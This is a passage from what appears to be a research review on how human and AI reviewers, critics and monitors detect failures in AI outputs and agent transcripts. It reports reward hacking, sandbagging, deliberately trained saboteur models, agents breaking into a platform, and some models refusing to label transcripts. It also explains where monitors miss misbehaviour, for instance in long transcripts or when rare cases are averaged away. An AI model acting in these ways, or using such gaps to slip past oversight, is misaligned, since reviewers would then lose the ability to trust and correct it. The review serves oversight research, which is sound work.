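| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |

A team using the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 was safer, while a team using OpenAI's moderation tool could conclude the opposite. The human labels show little difference between the models, and the HarmBench gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

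Changing the cutoff on a scale can matter as much as changing the evaluator. One AI judge scored harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did. A developer who raised the cutoff between two model versions could report a large improvement that hadn't happened.

These figures describe automated evaluators, and the reference labels came from one person, so they aren't miss rates for human reviewers. Some disagreements were plain errors, such as the moderation tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues note that even with a clear criterion, a human annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because they can't tell that it is false.

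### Borderline cases in government tests

Government testers had similar problems in two joint exercises by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Britain and elsewhere. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models in ten languages. Annotators had to decide whether a detailed factual description of a crime counted as encouraging it, and they sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. The testers also added a "not applicable" label partway through because some responses didn't fit the original categories.

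In one case, a user had a lock of another person's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice and a warning. An AI judge accepted the response because it was factual and included the warning, but a human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the test.

Vij and colleagues report that when a response in English and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, the responses themselves really differed in more than 80% of cases. So unclear criteria don't explain most of the differences this exercise found between languages.

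The other exercise, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a transcript showed any harm. For example, they had to judge whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. The answer determines whether completing the task counts as a pass or a failure, so Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on it before anyone reads the transcripts.

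Annotators also handled unclear cases differently. Some chose pass or fail anyway, while others more readily marked a case "not applicable". Each model had 156 tasks per language, and the testers calculated the pass rate as the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks. Suppose two annotators read the same transcripts, in which 60 tasks are clear passes, 66 are clear failures and 30 are unclear. An annotator who passes half of the unclear cases reports a pass rate of 48% (75/156), while one who marks all 30 "not applicable" reports 38% (60/156).

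A list that contains only failures can also lead to false positives. The testers' first instructions for their AI judges described ways to fail but not ways to pass, and the judges flagged some successful outcomes as failures. The testers rewrote the instructions to define both.

### The cost of a narrow rubric

Naming the faults to look for works well when the people who write the rubric know what can go wrong. Suppose reviewers with a list find 60% of the failures on it and 5% of all others, while reviewers with an open question find 35% of every kind. If a fifth of the failures are missing from the list, reviewers who use it still find more overall, 49% compared with 35%. If three-fifths are missing, they find only 27%. With these invented rates, reviewers with the open question find more once over about 45% of failures are unlisted.

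A developer can't know that share in advance, and it may be highest for a new model, which can fail in ways that older ones didn't. A total also counts all failures equally, even though an unlisted failure might be the most serious one, such as Claude's false tip to the police.

Open-ended questions make results harder to compare. If reviewers report twice as many problems in a new model as in the old one, the new model may be worse, or the new reviewers may be stricter. Clear definitions reduce this uncertainty, which is why Seah and colleagues recommend defining passes and failures as sharply as possible. But reviewers can agree with each other and all miss a fault they weren't asked about.

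Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of known harms with open exploration, though they say the right balance is unclear. Someone also has to decide how to treat what the open exploration finds. OpenAI's experts were free to say that the model felt off, but the company had no agreed way to weigh that remark against a good test score.

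## AI critics and monitors as aids to human reviewers

An AI critic can comment on the particular answer a reviewer is reading, including faults that the people who wrote the rubric didn't anticipate. A monitor acts earlier, by choosing which transcripts people read. Both can raise the detection rate, but they also increase false alarms, and people may check less carefully when they have help.

### Suggested flaws in summaries

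In an early test of AI critics, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labelers to list every fault they could find in short summaries of stories and articles. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and the passages were roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

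Unaided labelers found at least one fault in 54% of the model's own summaries, and labelers with suggestions found one in 78%. The suggestions might simply have made people more inclined to complain. A better test used summaries in which the writer had deliberately included a subtle flaw and recorded what it was. Labelers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with suggestions. Each of these two figures has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error and probably isn't due to chance.

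The writers of these summaries also judged whether the labelers' criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from unaided labelers and 71% from those with help, so the suggestions hardly changed the share that was invalid. But labelers with help made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the acceptance rates imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

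Even with the model's help, labelers missed the intended flaw more than half the time. They edited only 15% of the suggestions they adopted, so they mostly had to find whatever the model's criticisms left out through their own reading. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the model's yes-or-no verdicts on summaries reflected flaws that its written criticisms didn't mention.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

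Two years later, OpenAI tested critics on code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

Contractors created most of CriticGPT's training material by inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. In one example, the original code created several separate lists, but the altered code created several references to a single list, so a change to one would change them all. A reviewer can see this bug in one line, but only if they know how Python handles that expression. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, then rated several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT learned through RLHF to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

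The contractors had access to a critic while they planted bugs. The researchers asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, and to try a trickier bug if it caught the bug all three times. They didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find. Critics might therefore catch a larger share of bugs planted without the rule. Nobody screened the bugs against human reviewers in the same way, so the rule probably made the models compare less favorably with people.

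CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained mostly on bugs planted by the same method as those in the test. That can't explain the whole result, since ordinary ChatGPT, which lacked this training, also caught many more of the planted bugs than people did.

The human reviewers were experienced programmers from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per item, could run the code and consult manuals, and could decline a task, which they did only 4% of the time. McAleese and colleagues consider them typical of the contractors OpenAI used, and accept that some programmers could surely have beaten the models.

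In the human-AI teams, each contractor started from a draft containing CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add others. The contractors mostly kept or deleted comments and less often added their own.

| Reviewer | Real bugs | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Caught the fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Caught many more | Many more, though fewer than ChatGPT |
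| Contractor with CriticGPT | Caught about as many as CriticGPT alone | Fewer than CriticGPT alone |

The person thus contributed to the team mainly by removing false alarms. Contractors without help caught fewer bugs, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to three causes. The most important was that contractors wrote short reviews, with fewer comments than they made with a critic's help. Some also lacked specialized knowledge that a task required, such as knowledge of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues based this ranking on reading the reviews, not on an experiment that varied each cause.

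The first cause may be partly a failure to report, since the study scored only what contractors wrote.

The researchers also tested the critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had caught. These were less severe and easier for people to find. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons on these bugs, compared with more than 80% on planted bugs. The planted-bug result therefore overstates how often raters would prefer CriticGPT on mistakes that people already catch. Neither test measured how CriticGPT would do on natural mistakes that everyone had missed.

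The test material was also easier to review than an agent's work. The answers were short, came from a single file and usually had a fault that a critic could point to in one place. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which strain a reader's memory the most.

### More comments, more invented bugs

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

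reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

The reward score is a separate model's prediction of how highly contractors would rate the critique. The researchers set the length bonus themselves. To get long candidates, they forced the critic to start a new quotation where it might have stopped, sampled four continuations and kept the best two. They repeated this for four rounds.

In an invented example, a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0, and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. If a bonus of 0.1 is added for each comment, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. The totals are equal at a bonus of 0.2, and at 0.3 the long critique's total is higher, 1.9 to 1.6.

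Changing the bonus is like moving a reviewer's threshold, in that the critic catches more problems only by raising more false alarms and gets no better at telling the two apart. Adding a person did improve this tradeoff: for a given level of completeness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the models did at any setting the researchers tried. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each one.

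Some invented or exaggerated comments look much like the good ones. One problem from Perry and colleagues asked for code that opens files only from a given folder. ChatGPT's solution accepted any path that began with "/safedir", including paths in a different folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this flaw but overstated the seriousness of other issues in the same critique. A reviewer without security knowledge would have had trouble telling which comment mattered.

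### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

CriticGPT also found faults that human raters had missed. The researchers ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

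Selection alone could produce much of the fourfold gap if CriticGPT is good at picking out bad answers. The first group contains only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem, while the 6% appears to describe "flawless" answers in general. Some reviewers may also have accepted a complaint that was wrong. The gap therefore doesn't mean that a critique makes a reviewer four times as likely to notice a fault.

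In the other 76% of cases, the critique did not change the rating much, so reviewers considered most of CriticGPT's complaints about these answers mistaken or minor. CriticGPT still found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT, and the problems were more common among answers whose critiques had high reward scores. A developer could use those scores to decide which answers people should reread first.

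### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

OpenAI's next reviewer, part of its Codex coding system, searches the whole project and runs code instead of reading a short answer. In human evaluations, this access helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. The developers still had to choose between the two goals. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to catch somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want comments that maximize

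P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check an AI critic's comment, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing the bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If missing the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the comment needs a 75% chance. For a bug that could destroy a company's data, by the same calculation, even comments that are nearly always wrong would be worth making. A critic tuned for ordinary programming may therefore make far too few comments for a safety review.

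The company uses more sensitive checks when it trains models, since a false alarm there doesn't interrupt a programmer.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for changes written by people. These rates don't measure precision, because a developer can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. They also don't measure the detection rate, because they exclude bugs the reviewer didn't comment on. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but they give no figure and had no comparison group. They also warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee.

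### Monitors that choose what people read

A critic helps a person review a transcript already chosen for review, while a monitor finds the transcripts that need review. People need help finding them because they read transcripts slowly and often judge them poorly. On SHADE-Arena, a 2025 benchmark of agent transcripts, human readers had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.87 for the best model.

Researchers need transcripts with trustworthy labels to test monitors. In October 2025, METR introduced MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Its labels mainly cover reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by breaking the task's rules, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. The best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.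 At a false alarm rate of 5%, they caught 80% to 90% of the transcripts that contained the misbehavior.

These rates probably overstate the monitors' ability. Only 103 transcripts show unprompted reward hacking, and METR found those through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so cases that left no such clue are missing. In another 1,505 transcripts, researchers induced the misbehavior, mostly by instructing a model to misbehave, and many of these cases are obvious. METR considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

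The labels also depend on people, so a monitor that flagged a failure the labelers had overlooked would be marked down for a false alarm. METR presumed that 8,229 transcripts it hadn't fully reviewed were harmless, and expects about 6% of them, roughly 490, to be mislabeled. It left all 8,229 out when it measured the monitors.

Access to the model's written reasoning made a large difference in detecting sandbagging but little in detecting reward hacking. A model that cheats on a task usually leaves evidence in its code. A deliberately poor answer, however, can look the same as an honest failure, and some sandbagging may not look like a failure.

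In 2026 tests, leading models used as monitors also missed dangerous actions much more often in very long transcripts than in short ones, although checking a transcript in stages partly reduced the problem. A detection rate measured on short tasks therefore shouldn't be applied to an agent that has worked all day.

### High detection and many false alarms

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. The researchers left METR's prompt almost unchanged to keep the comparison fair, and a different prompt might have avoided these refusals.

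The same study concluded that current monitors aren't suitable where someone needs to catch nearly every failure, because making them more sensitive produces many more false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item about the findings, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

Failures are much more common in MALT than in ordinary work, so the second row of the table uses a more realistic prevalence of about 2%. This is the rate of severe overstatement that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found in the coding sessions described earlier. Both rows assume a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

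| Transcripts | Share with a failure | Failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,690 reviewed MALT transcripts | 62% | 1,508 | 51 | 97% |
| 10,000 sessions at a 2% prevalence | 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |

Even at 27% precision, the monitor cuts the number of transcripts a reviewer reads from 10,000 to 670, and more than one in four of those contains a failure instead of one in 50. Reading only flagged transcripts should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. However, reviewers never see the 20 failures that the monitor doesn't flag, no matter how careful they are.

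Monitors provide that benefit only if reviewers take the flags seriously. If a monitor flags 90% of failures and reviewers recognize and report 60% of those, the combined detection rate is 54%. According to MINT's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), Anthropic's staff had a queue of flags on training environments to review by the spring of 2026, and they sometimes dismissed correct ones. Reviewers who see three false alarms for every real failure may come to expect false alarms.

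Hall and Thompson consider monitors extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is, which doesn't require catching every case. If the error rates are known, the calculation is

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the monitor flags 6.7% of sessions, so the estimated prevalence is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. If the false alarm rate on these sessions were actually 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 3.1%. When failures are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. A developer would need people to read a sample of transcripts from the same setting to measure that rate accurately.

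Investigators sometimes must rely on AI to read transcripts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that its AI agents may have made errors that its staff didn't catch. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, as Anthropic's monitor had done when it accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulation.

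### An audit in which the averages hid the evidence

A monitor can identify the right transcripts and still summarize them misleadingly. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five models, of which three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it and two were harmless.

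An automated agent tested the models with about 700 starting instructions. It produced around 2,100 transcripts, scored each for several kinds of concerning behavior, and wrote an overall report. Sam Bowman, a researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

The automated report and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three altered models. Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three altered models and below 50% for the other two. The decisive evidence against the two models the report missed came from reading their highest-scoring transcripts.

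The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries and scores for individual transcripts, but the overall report left it out, and the sabotage barely changed the average scores. If 10 out of 2,000 transcripts score 9 on a ten-point scale but would have scored 2 had the model been harmless, the average rises by only 0.035. All five models, including the harmless ones, also behaved erratically in many other transcripts, which made such a small rise even harder to see.

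The human reader therefore contributed mainly by looking at the extreme scores instead of the average score, and by recognizing that a few clear cases mattered more than many vague ones. One useful score measured bizarre behavior in general, not sabotage. A program could also have selected the highest-scoring transcripts, but someone still had to judge what they showed.

This was a small and fairly easy test. One auditor judged five models, and coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32. Bowman also knew that the task was to find saboteurs, which would have made sabotage easier to notice than in a routine audit. The altered models acted openly at least some of the time, and a model that never did so might leave nothing for either reader to find. The test was harder in one respect, because the harmless models behaved worse than the ones Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues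 say the automated audit alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had compared those models with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When help makes reviewers worse

A critic's mistakes can harm a review by convincing the reviewer of a wrong verdict or by not flagging a failure that the reviewer would have found alone.

The first danger is that reviewers rely on the model too much, which is clearest in fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 online workers judge claims with the help of either search results or a model's explanation. People with explanations worked faster than those with search results and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the model when its explanation was wrong. Average accuracy hides this harm because the explanations help on claims the model gets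 right.

The researchers then had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance, but people still weren't significantly more accurate than those given search results. Showing people both search results and an explanation was no better than showing them search results alone, so they apparently didn't use the search results to correct the explanation.

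*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts in AI outputs, found that help from an AI assistant improved their accuracy. But people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability. The study also found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either kind alone, so a developer can benefit from an AI's verdict without showing it to the human rater.

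The risk that reviewers will overlook a failure because the critic didn't mention it is harder to measure. In an invented example, reviewers working alone catch 40% of failures. With a critic, they catch 90% of the failures it comments on but, because they have come to trust it, only 20% of those it doesn't mention. If the critic comments on 70% of failures, reviewers catch 69% overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). If it comments on fewer than about 29%, they catch fewer failures than they would alone.

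An AI critic might comment on most ordinary bugs but few failures of a new kind. Reviewers who relied on it could then become worse at finding the new kind, even though its average effect looked excellent. Contractors working with CriticGPT seldom added comments of their own, perhaps because they had come to depend on it or because they had little to add. Researchers could test for this dependence by planting failures that the critic is known to miss and comparing how often reviewers find them with and without its comments.

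### Critiques, evidence and debate

Critiques can fail to help people reach the right verdict even when they don't mislead anyone. In another experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that worked and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running them. Critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs this hard to tell apart, but used only one critique for each. The critiques came from an early critic that couldn't find the bugs, so a stronger one might have helped.

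In a debate, one AI model argues against what another tells the reviewer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The models could read the passage and quote from it. The human judges couldn't read it, but they could see which quotations were genuine.

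These judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate. Much of that gain may come from the quotations, which gave the judges information the other group lacked. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison, using human debaters on similar questions. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. This ten-point difference is better evidence that having a debater argue the other side helps.

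| Study | Help given | Task | Comparison | With the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Critiques | Find the intended flaw in a summary | 27% alone | 45% |
| McAleese and colleagues | Critiques | Pick the program that works | No critiques | No significant difference |
| Si and colleagues | Explanation | Judge a claim | Search results | Similar accuracy, but worse when the explanation was wrong |
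| Khan and colleagues | Debate between models | Answer questions about an unseen passage | 60% without passage or debate | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate between people | Answer questions about an unseen passage | 74% with one adviser | 84% |

The percentages don't show which method works best, because the tasks and comparisons differ. Finding a flaw in a summary is harder than choosing between two answers, where guessing is right half the time. In earlier debate experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people read only one or two rounds of written arguments, and their accuracy on questions about a passage didn't improve. Whether debate helps may therefore depend on details such as the debaters' skill or the chance to challenge a claim.

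Quoted evidence is more useful to a reviewer than a verdict alone because the reviewer can check it. If a critic calls an agent's summary unreliable, for example, it should be easier to verify that claim when the critic also points to an empty tool result. Badly chosen quotes can still mislead. Two lines from a long log may look damning until the reviewer sees the message in which the user gave permission.

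Debate could bring out that missing message, since the opposing side would have a reason to quote it. But the debate experiments began with a question and two possible answers, and a reviewer with a long transcript often doesn't know what to ask. If the debate is about whether the tests passed, the reviewer won't learn from it that the agent also deleted a file unless one of the debaters mentions it.

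## Changes to human review, from planted failures to second readers

Developers can also try to raise the detection rate by planting failures for reviewers to find, training the reviewers, adding second readers or giving each reader a different job. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from airports, hospitals, scientific journals and ordinary software, so it is less certain how well they would work on transcripts.

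### Planted targets in visual search

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report the threat learn immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and measures their performance.

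*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't. The airports may have differed in other ways, though, and the performance data are classified, so laboratory experiments are easier to interpret.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a weapon. The researchers interrupted the search with ten bursts of 40 bags. In each burst, half the bags contained a weapon and the volunteers received feedback on their answers. The volunteers then missed rare weapons no more often than common ones. But their false alarms also rose, and d′, a measure of how well they could tell bags with weapons from bags without, stayed about the same. The bursts had therefore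 mainly made them more willing to report a weapon. In two later studies, with cytologists and newly trained baggage screeners, bursts also raised d′.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only the bursts raised detection of rare targets. The bursts add 400 bags to every 1,000, or 40% more work, and their effect wears off within a few dozen searches.

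Planted targets can also be spread through the work. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary searches. The percentages cover only the ordinary searches.

| Target | Found without planting | Found with planting |
|---|---|---|
| Letter used for 80% of planted targets | 70.5% | 78.9% |
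| Letter used for 20% of planted targets | 66.9% | 69.9% (not a significant rise) |

In an earlier experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggests this is because, with planted targets, people looked first at letters that resembled the one planted most often but didn't look at more letters before giving up.

False alarms stayed below 2% in these experiments, probably because a T is easy to recognize once someone looks at it. Chen and Howe gave people a harder task, finding fuzzy disks that resembled tumors against a noisy background. They compared two uses of the same working time. In one, two people searched every image. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images with planted disks, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Additional readers checked some of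 the results in both versions.

Planting raised the detection rate, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no higher. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial but recommended against one. Only 14 people, mostly students, did the initial searching, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in d′.

### Planting failures among transcripts

If 1% of a company's transcripts contain a failure, the company would have to add 100 bad transcripts for every 1,000 real ones to raise prevalence to 10%, which is 10% more reading. To reach 50%, as in the bursts, it would have to add 980, which nearly doubles the reading.

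The benefit would probably depend on the kind of failure. Sixteen empty tool results are hard to mistake for anything else, so reviewers who expect such failures might find more of them with few extra false alarms. Whether an answer is too flattering is a matter of degree, so planting flattering answers might only lower the reviewers' threshold for flagging one. In a set of 10,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain a failure, reviewers with a d′ of 2.0 who catch 58% of failures would find 26 more if they moved to a neutral threshold, but they would also raise about 1,200 more false alarms.

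Reviewers may also get no better at finding kinds of failure that nobody has thought to plant. If a company plants only false claims about tests, for example, its reviewers may be no more likely to notice a fabricated tip to the police.

Planted failures show how much reviewers miss, so they are useful even if they don't improve anyone's attention. If reviewers report 40 of 100 planted failures, their detection rate on failures of that kind is about 40%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 50%. The company can use this rate to calculate how common such failures could still be when reviewers report none in a random sample. It also has to keep a list of the planted transcripts, so nobody investigates an invented incident or trains a model on it.

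Telling reviewers which planted failures they missed is worthwhile, but feedback on every transcript might backfire. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on visual search. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and this shift was larger when they got feedback after every search. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which reminds people how rare targets are. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

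Some researchers have instead told people that they missed targets when they hadn't. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that this helps. A company that did this to its staff would give them good reason to distrust all later feedback.

Another approach is to ask reviewers a different question. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people pointed to the item that most resembled the target, instead of answering whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people had to pick something even when the display contained no target. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

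Transcript reviewers could similarly mark the most suspicious passage in every transcript and leave the verdict to a second reader. That reader would still see mostly harmless passages, but would judge a few paragraphs instead of a novel-length log.

### Training peer reviewers

Medical journals have tested training on a task much closer to reading transcripts. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for a medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found, so making reviewers personally accountable may not be enough to make them notice more.

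*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) then tested whether training improves peer review. The study randomly assigned reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to a one-day workshop, a self-taught course or no training. During the study, each reviewer received up to three papers describing clinical trials, each paper with nine major errors inserted. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, or 29%, before training.

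| Group | Errors found 2–3 months after training | Errors found about six months later | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 of 9 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) | 84% |
| Self-taught course | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) | 92% |

Trained reviewers found up to one more error than untrained ones, but still missed about two-thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustments for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. The trained reviewers' scores hadn't fallen, but the untrained group had improved more, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to find.

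The workshop took a full day and did no better than the course, which reviewers could do at home. More than 80% of the people who took either one expected their reviews to improve.

The trial can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or just made them harsher. Every paper deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have looked perfect. Reviewers may also have stopped listing errors once they had enough to justify rejecting a paper, which would make detection look worse than it was. Early stopping can't explain all the misses, though. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection reported biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, even though it was the error reviewers found most often.

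Later reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomized trials up to April 2022, but only one supplied a result on finding errors. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7, which matches the results for the third *BMJ* paper. Cochrane has low confidence in this result. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods.

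Training may work better for a narrower task. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using a structured online tool were more accurate than journals' usual process at spotting trial reports that left out required information. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool. Checking whether a paper reports something is also easier than judging whether its method is sound. Checking whether each claimed test appears in a transcript's log is a similarly narrow task.

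People can also learn what harmless items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes experiments in which novices learned 14 categories of permitted items instead of the threats. They could then search simulated baggage effectively by looking for anything outside those categories. This might suit transcript review, where nobody can list every failure in advance. But an agent's ordinary behavior is much more varied than the contents of a suitcase, and many failures look ordinary.

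### Second readers of mammograms

Breast screening programs in several countries have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what the second radiologist added in 99,013 screenings.

| | First reader alone | Both readers | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women called back for more tests | 2,928 | 3,540 | 612 |
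| Cancers found | 616 | 698 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |
| Share of callbacks that found cancer | 21.0% | 19.7% | 13.4% |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%. Finding each additional cancer took about 1,200 more readings and led to six or seven more false alarms. That may well be worthwhile for cancer, but a company would have to decide whether it is for a misleading summary of some code.

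These figures leave out cancers that both radiologists missed, so they don't give a detection rate. Some of those cancers appear later, between screening rounds. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covers 28,636 women, reports a detection rate of 94.8% for double reading and 87.8% for single reading. If all the cancers that appeared between rounds count as misses, the rates are about 90% and 84%. The gain is six or seven percentage points either way. The readers disagreed or needed a consensus decision on 5.6% of the mammograms, which added to the cost.

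The same study tested a cheaper rule, using two readers for a woman's first screening and one for later screenings. It found 138 cancers, compared with 137 for single reading and 148 for double reading, so the rule lost nearly all the benefit of double reading. A company that wants second readers for only some transcripts needs a good way to predict which ones the first reader will miss something in.

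OpenAI's study of CriticGPT included a small test of second readers. A second contractor reviewed some of the ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless" and gave 6% of them a poor rating. Nobody had planted errors in these answers, so the second contractor could have been wrong about some of the 6%.

### When readers share a blind spot

How much additional readers help depends heavily on whether they miss the same failures. If three readers each have an independent 40% chance of catching a given failure, the chance that at least one of them catches it is about 78% (1 − 0.6³).

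But a reader could also have a 40% detection rate because half the failures are invisible to everyone on the team and the reader catches 80% of the rest. The readers might all lack the necessary knowledge, for example, or work from a rubric that doesn't mention the problem. Together, three of these readers catch only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 50%, of all failures.

| Number of readers | Every failure equally easy to catch | Half invisible, 80% of the rest caught |
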